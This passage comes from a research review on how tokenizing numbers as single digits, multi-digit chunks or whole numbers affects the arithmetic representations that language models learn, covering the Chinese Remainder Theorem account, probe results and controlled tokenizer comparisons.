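Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If two numbers have no common divisor greater than 1, the remainders after division by each of them determine the remainder after division by their product. For example, a decimal digit that is odd and leaves 3 after division by 5 can only be 3. A model can therefore split the addition of last digits into two independent problems, one with two possible answers and one with five. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way. Base 16 has no such split. A base-16 digit that is odd and leaves 3 after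 division by 8 could be 3 or 11, because every number that leaves 3 after division by 8 is odd.

The theorem fits all three results, but it doesn't explain why the base-16 model failed to learn even and odd. Parity is as useful in base 16 as in base 10, because knowing it rules out half of the possible last digits in both bases, whether or not a second, independent remainder is available. For instance, 7 + 12 is an odd number plus an even one, so the last digit of the sum is odd in both bases (19 in base 10, 13 in base 16).

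The theorem also fits three-digit tokens awkwardly. Each token requires addition modulo 1,000, and 1,000 splits into the factors 8 and 125, so a model that followed the theorem would use remainders modulo 8 and 125, not 2 and 5. The split into 2 and 5 applies to single digits, which are not separate inputs when a token holds three digits.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to four layers to add modulo many different numbers, including primes and powers of two such as 64 and 256. Each neuron learned a wave of a single frequency whatever the modulus was, and the number of different frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. The factors of the modulus made little difference to what the networks learned, which is evidence against the idea that networks need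 a modulus with suitable factors.

McCracken and colleagues call the common method an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact version, each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer is in all the sets. In the approximate version, each neuron is active for answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one for which neurons with several different frequencies are all active. This works even for a prime modulus, which has no smaller factors.

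By this account, we should expect the scattered frequencies in base 16, but the regular periods in bases 10 and 15 need explaining. The comparison isn't exact, because McCracken's networks added single-token numbers without carries. Uneven groups can't explain the difference between the bases either, since they would make the last digit useful in base 16 too.

If the base-16 model adds accurately, its lack of readable remainders shows that addition with several tokens per number doesn't force a model to learn them, but if it adds poorly, the missing remainders may only mean that training failed. Testing more bases would also help, because the theorem predicts that base 9 (3 × 3) will behave like base 16, while base 14 (2 × 7) will give readable remainders for 2, 7 and 14.

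### Changing the question and the answer separately

None of these experiments uses single-digit tokens. Baeumel and colleagues included them in a training experiment in their 2026 study of tokenization as supervision, changing the tokens in the question and the answer separately. All their models learned the same addition problems, with numbers and answers up to 999. Each model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of Fu's.

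In the main experiment, they reversed the digits, so that 578 became 875. The model then writes the units digit first, as people do when they add on paper, and never has to look ahead for a carry. They trained 720 models with different seeds and settings, and examined the five best saved versions for each combination of tokens. The table gives these versions' average accuracy on 500 new problems and shows which digits of the answer probes could read at the equals sign, before the model wrote anything.

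| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Accuracy | Linear probe | Circular probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single digits | single digits | 100% | units | units |
| whole numbers | single digits | 98.6% | units | units |
| single digits | whole number | 98.9% | all three digits | all three digits |
| whole numbers | whole number | 85.3% | all three, units less clearly | none |

The digits a model prepares depend on how the answer is tokenized, even when the question is tokenized differently. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that output tokens shape a model's internal states and that input tokens make little difference.

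Their circular probes point to an exception. The last two rows have the same kind of answer, but the digits of the answer had a circular format only when the question was written in single digits. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model in the last row stores its digits in some other format. This fits the reasoning about Fu's single-token models, that nothing in the task makes 10 special if both the question and the answer consist of whole-number tokens. Writing the question in single digits makes 10 special even when the answer is one token.

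In Baeumel's experiment, every model trained on the same set of about 500,000 sums and saw each about 100 times on average, so neither the choice of sums nor the amount of repetition can explain the differences between models, as they might in Fu's. Accuracy could still explain them, because the model without a circular format was also the least accurate. The experiments also differ in what they probe. Baeumel's probes read the answer from a hidden state, while Fu's read each number from its embedding.

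When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits in the normal order, input tokens mattered more. In this order, a model has to anticipate carries before it writes the first digit. The models they probed that wrote answers in single-digit tokens all solved every test problem, but a linear probe on the last layer could read the later digits better in some than in others.

| Tokens in the question | Second digit | Third digit |
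|---|---|---|
| single digits | 29% | 13% |
| whole numbers | 69% | 56% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The gap may arise because attention can select individual digits when each has its own token, while a whole-number token provides all three at once. Gemma 2 and Qwen correspond to the first row. Therefore, if a probe finds little information about the later digits of a sum in these models, that isn't evidence that they add badly.

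### Why Llama 3 has readable remainders anyway

The probes can't read remainders from Fu's single-token models for numbers up to 999, but they read them almost perfectly from Llama 3's embeddings of the same numbers. These results are compatible because Llama 3 learned the tokens not just from short sums but also from dates, lists, prices, ordinals and pieces of longer numbers. In the experiments on web text, remainders became partly readable even when no number could influence another, so a model can learn them from text without any arithmetic.

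Llama 3's training text also contains calculations with longer numbers, which could strengthen the same structure. But the pattern of remainders suggests that wrapping at 1,000 isn't its main source. These are Llama 3 8B's scores from Fu and colleagues' linear probes, as kappa in percent.

| Remainder after division by | Does it survive dropping 1,000? | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 10 | yes | 100.0 |
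| 4 | yes | 82.0 |
| 8 | yes | 54.5 |
| 3 | no | 99.8 |
| 6 | no | 97.4 |

Remainders by 3 and 6 are easier to read than remainders by 4 and 8, the opposite of what we would expect if the scores came mainly from long additions. GPT-2's results are further evidence against that explanation. Its scores for 2, 5 and 10 are nearly perfect too, even though its irregular tokenizer doesn't set up a regular series of problems modulo 1,000.

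Fu and colleagues suggest that the preference for periods of 2, 5 and 10 in models trained on text comes from the tokenizer. Their addition experiments show that the tokenizer can produce this preference in models trained without text. They don't show that it does so in Llama 3, because people's use of round numbers and last digits in its training text would favor the same periods.

### Ordinary text with only the tokenizer changed

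Most controlled comparisons of number tokenizers measure accuracy. Dutulescu and colleagues cite experiments by Yang and colleagues (2024) in which single-digit tokens consistently led to better arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* trained small models based on GPT-2 from scratch, with 30 million different examples per numerical task. Of the two schemes that spread a number over several tokens, single digits did better, although they used the most tokens. The paper's own method, BitToken, uses one token per number and did best of all, with near-perfect results on comparisons and single calculations. Models can therefore do accurate arithmetic with single-token numbers if the embeddings are suitable.

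In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) pretrained language models that differed only in their tokenizers and compared their accuracy with measures of how the tokenizers cut text. One measure scores how closely the cuts in a number match groups of three counted from the right. For 1234567, the ideal cuts come after the 1 and the 4. Llama 3 splits it into 123 · 456 · 7, which makes neither cut. Splitting it into single digits makes both, and four extra ones. Measures of this kind correlated with accuracy on tasks, which supports the idea that place value matters, but we can't tell from accuracy whether two models represent 37 in the same way.

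Another method is to change the tokenizer of an existing model. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* does this with cross-tokenizer distillation, which trains a model with a new tokenizer to imitate a model with the old one. The study examines whether different ways of grouping digits improve arithmetic without harming general language ability. Fitting a helix to the model's number representations before and after such a change would show whether they persist.

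*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best material for testing the shared-solution hypothesis. It trained and released 14 language models with different existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. The models have the same architecture, with about a billion parameters besides the embeddings, and learned from the same collection of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Their random starting weights also match, including the embeddings of any tokens that two models share.

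Altıntaş and colleagues used the models to test how typing errors, unusual characters and other changes to the text affect performance. Researchers could also use them to compare number representations directly. They could fit the helix to the hidden state at the token 37 in the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, and at the 7 of 37 in the model with Gemma 2's. Patching each fitted helix into its model during two-digit sums would then show whether both models use the helix, provided that they add well enough after training on only about 100 billion tokens.

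Even this comparison wouldn't isolate digit splitting completely, because the two tokenizers also have different vocabularies for words. The models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, so those with more efficient tokenizers received more text. The same number of tokens covered about 471 gigabytes of text with Gemma 2's tokenizer but only 100 with one that splits text into individual bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four further models on equal amounts of text to check how much this difference matters. For studying numbers, the ideal addition would be a pair of models whose tokenizers share a vocabulary for words but split digits differently.
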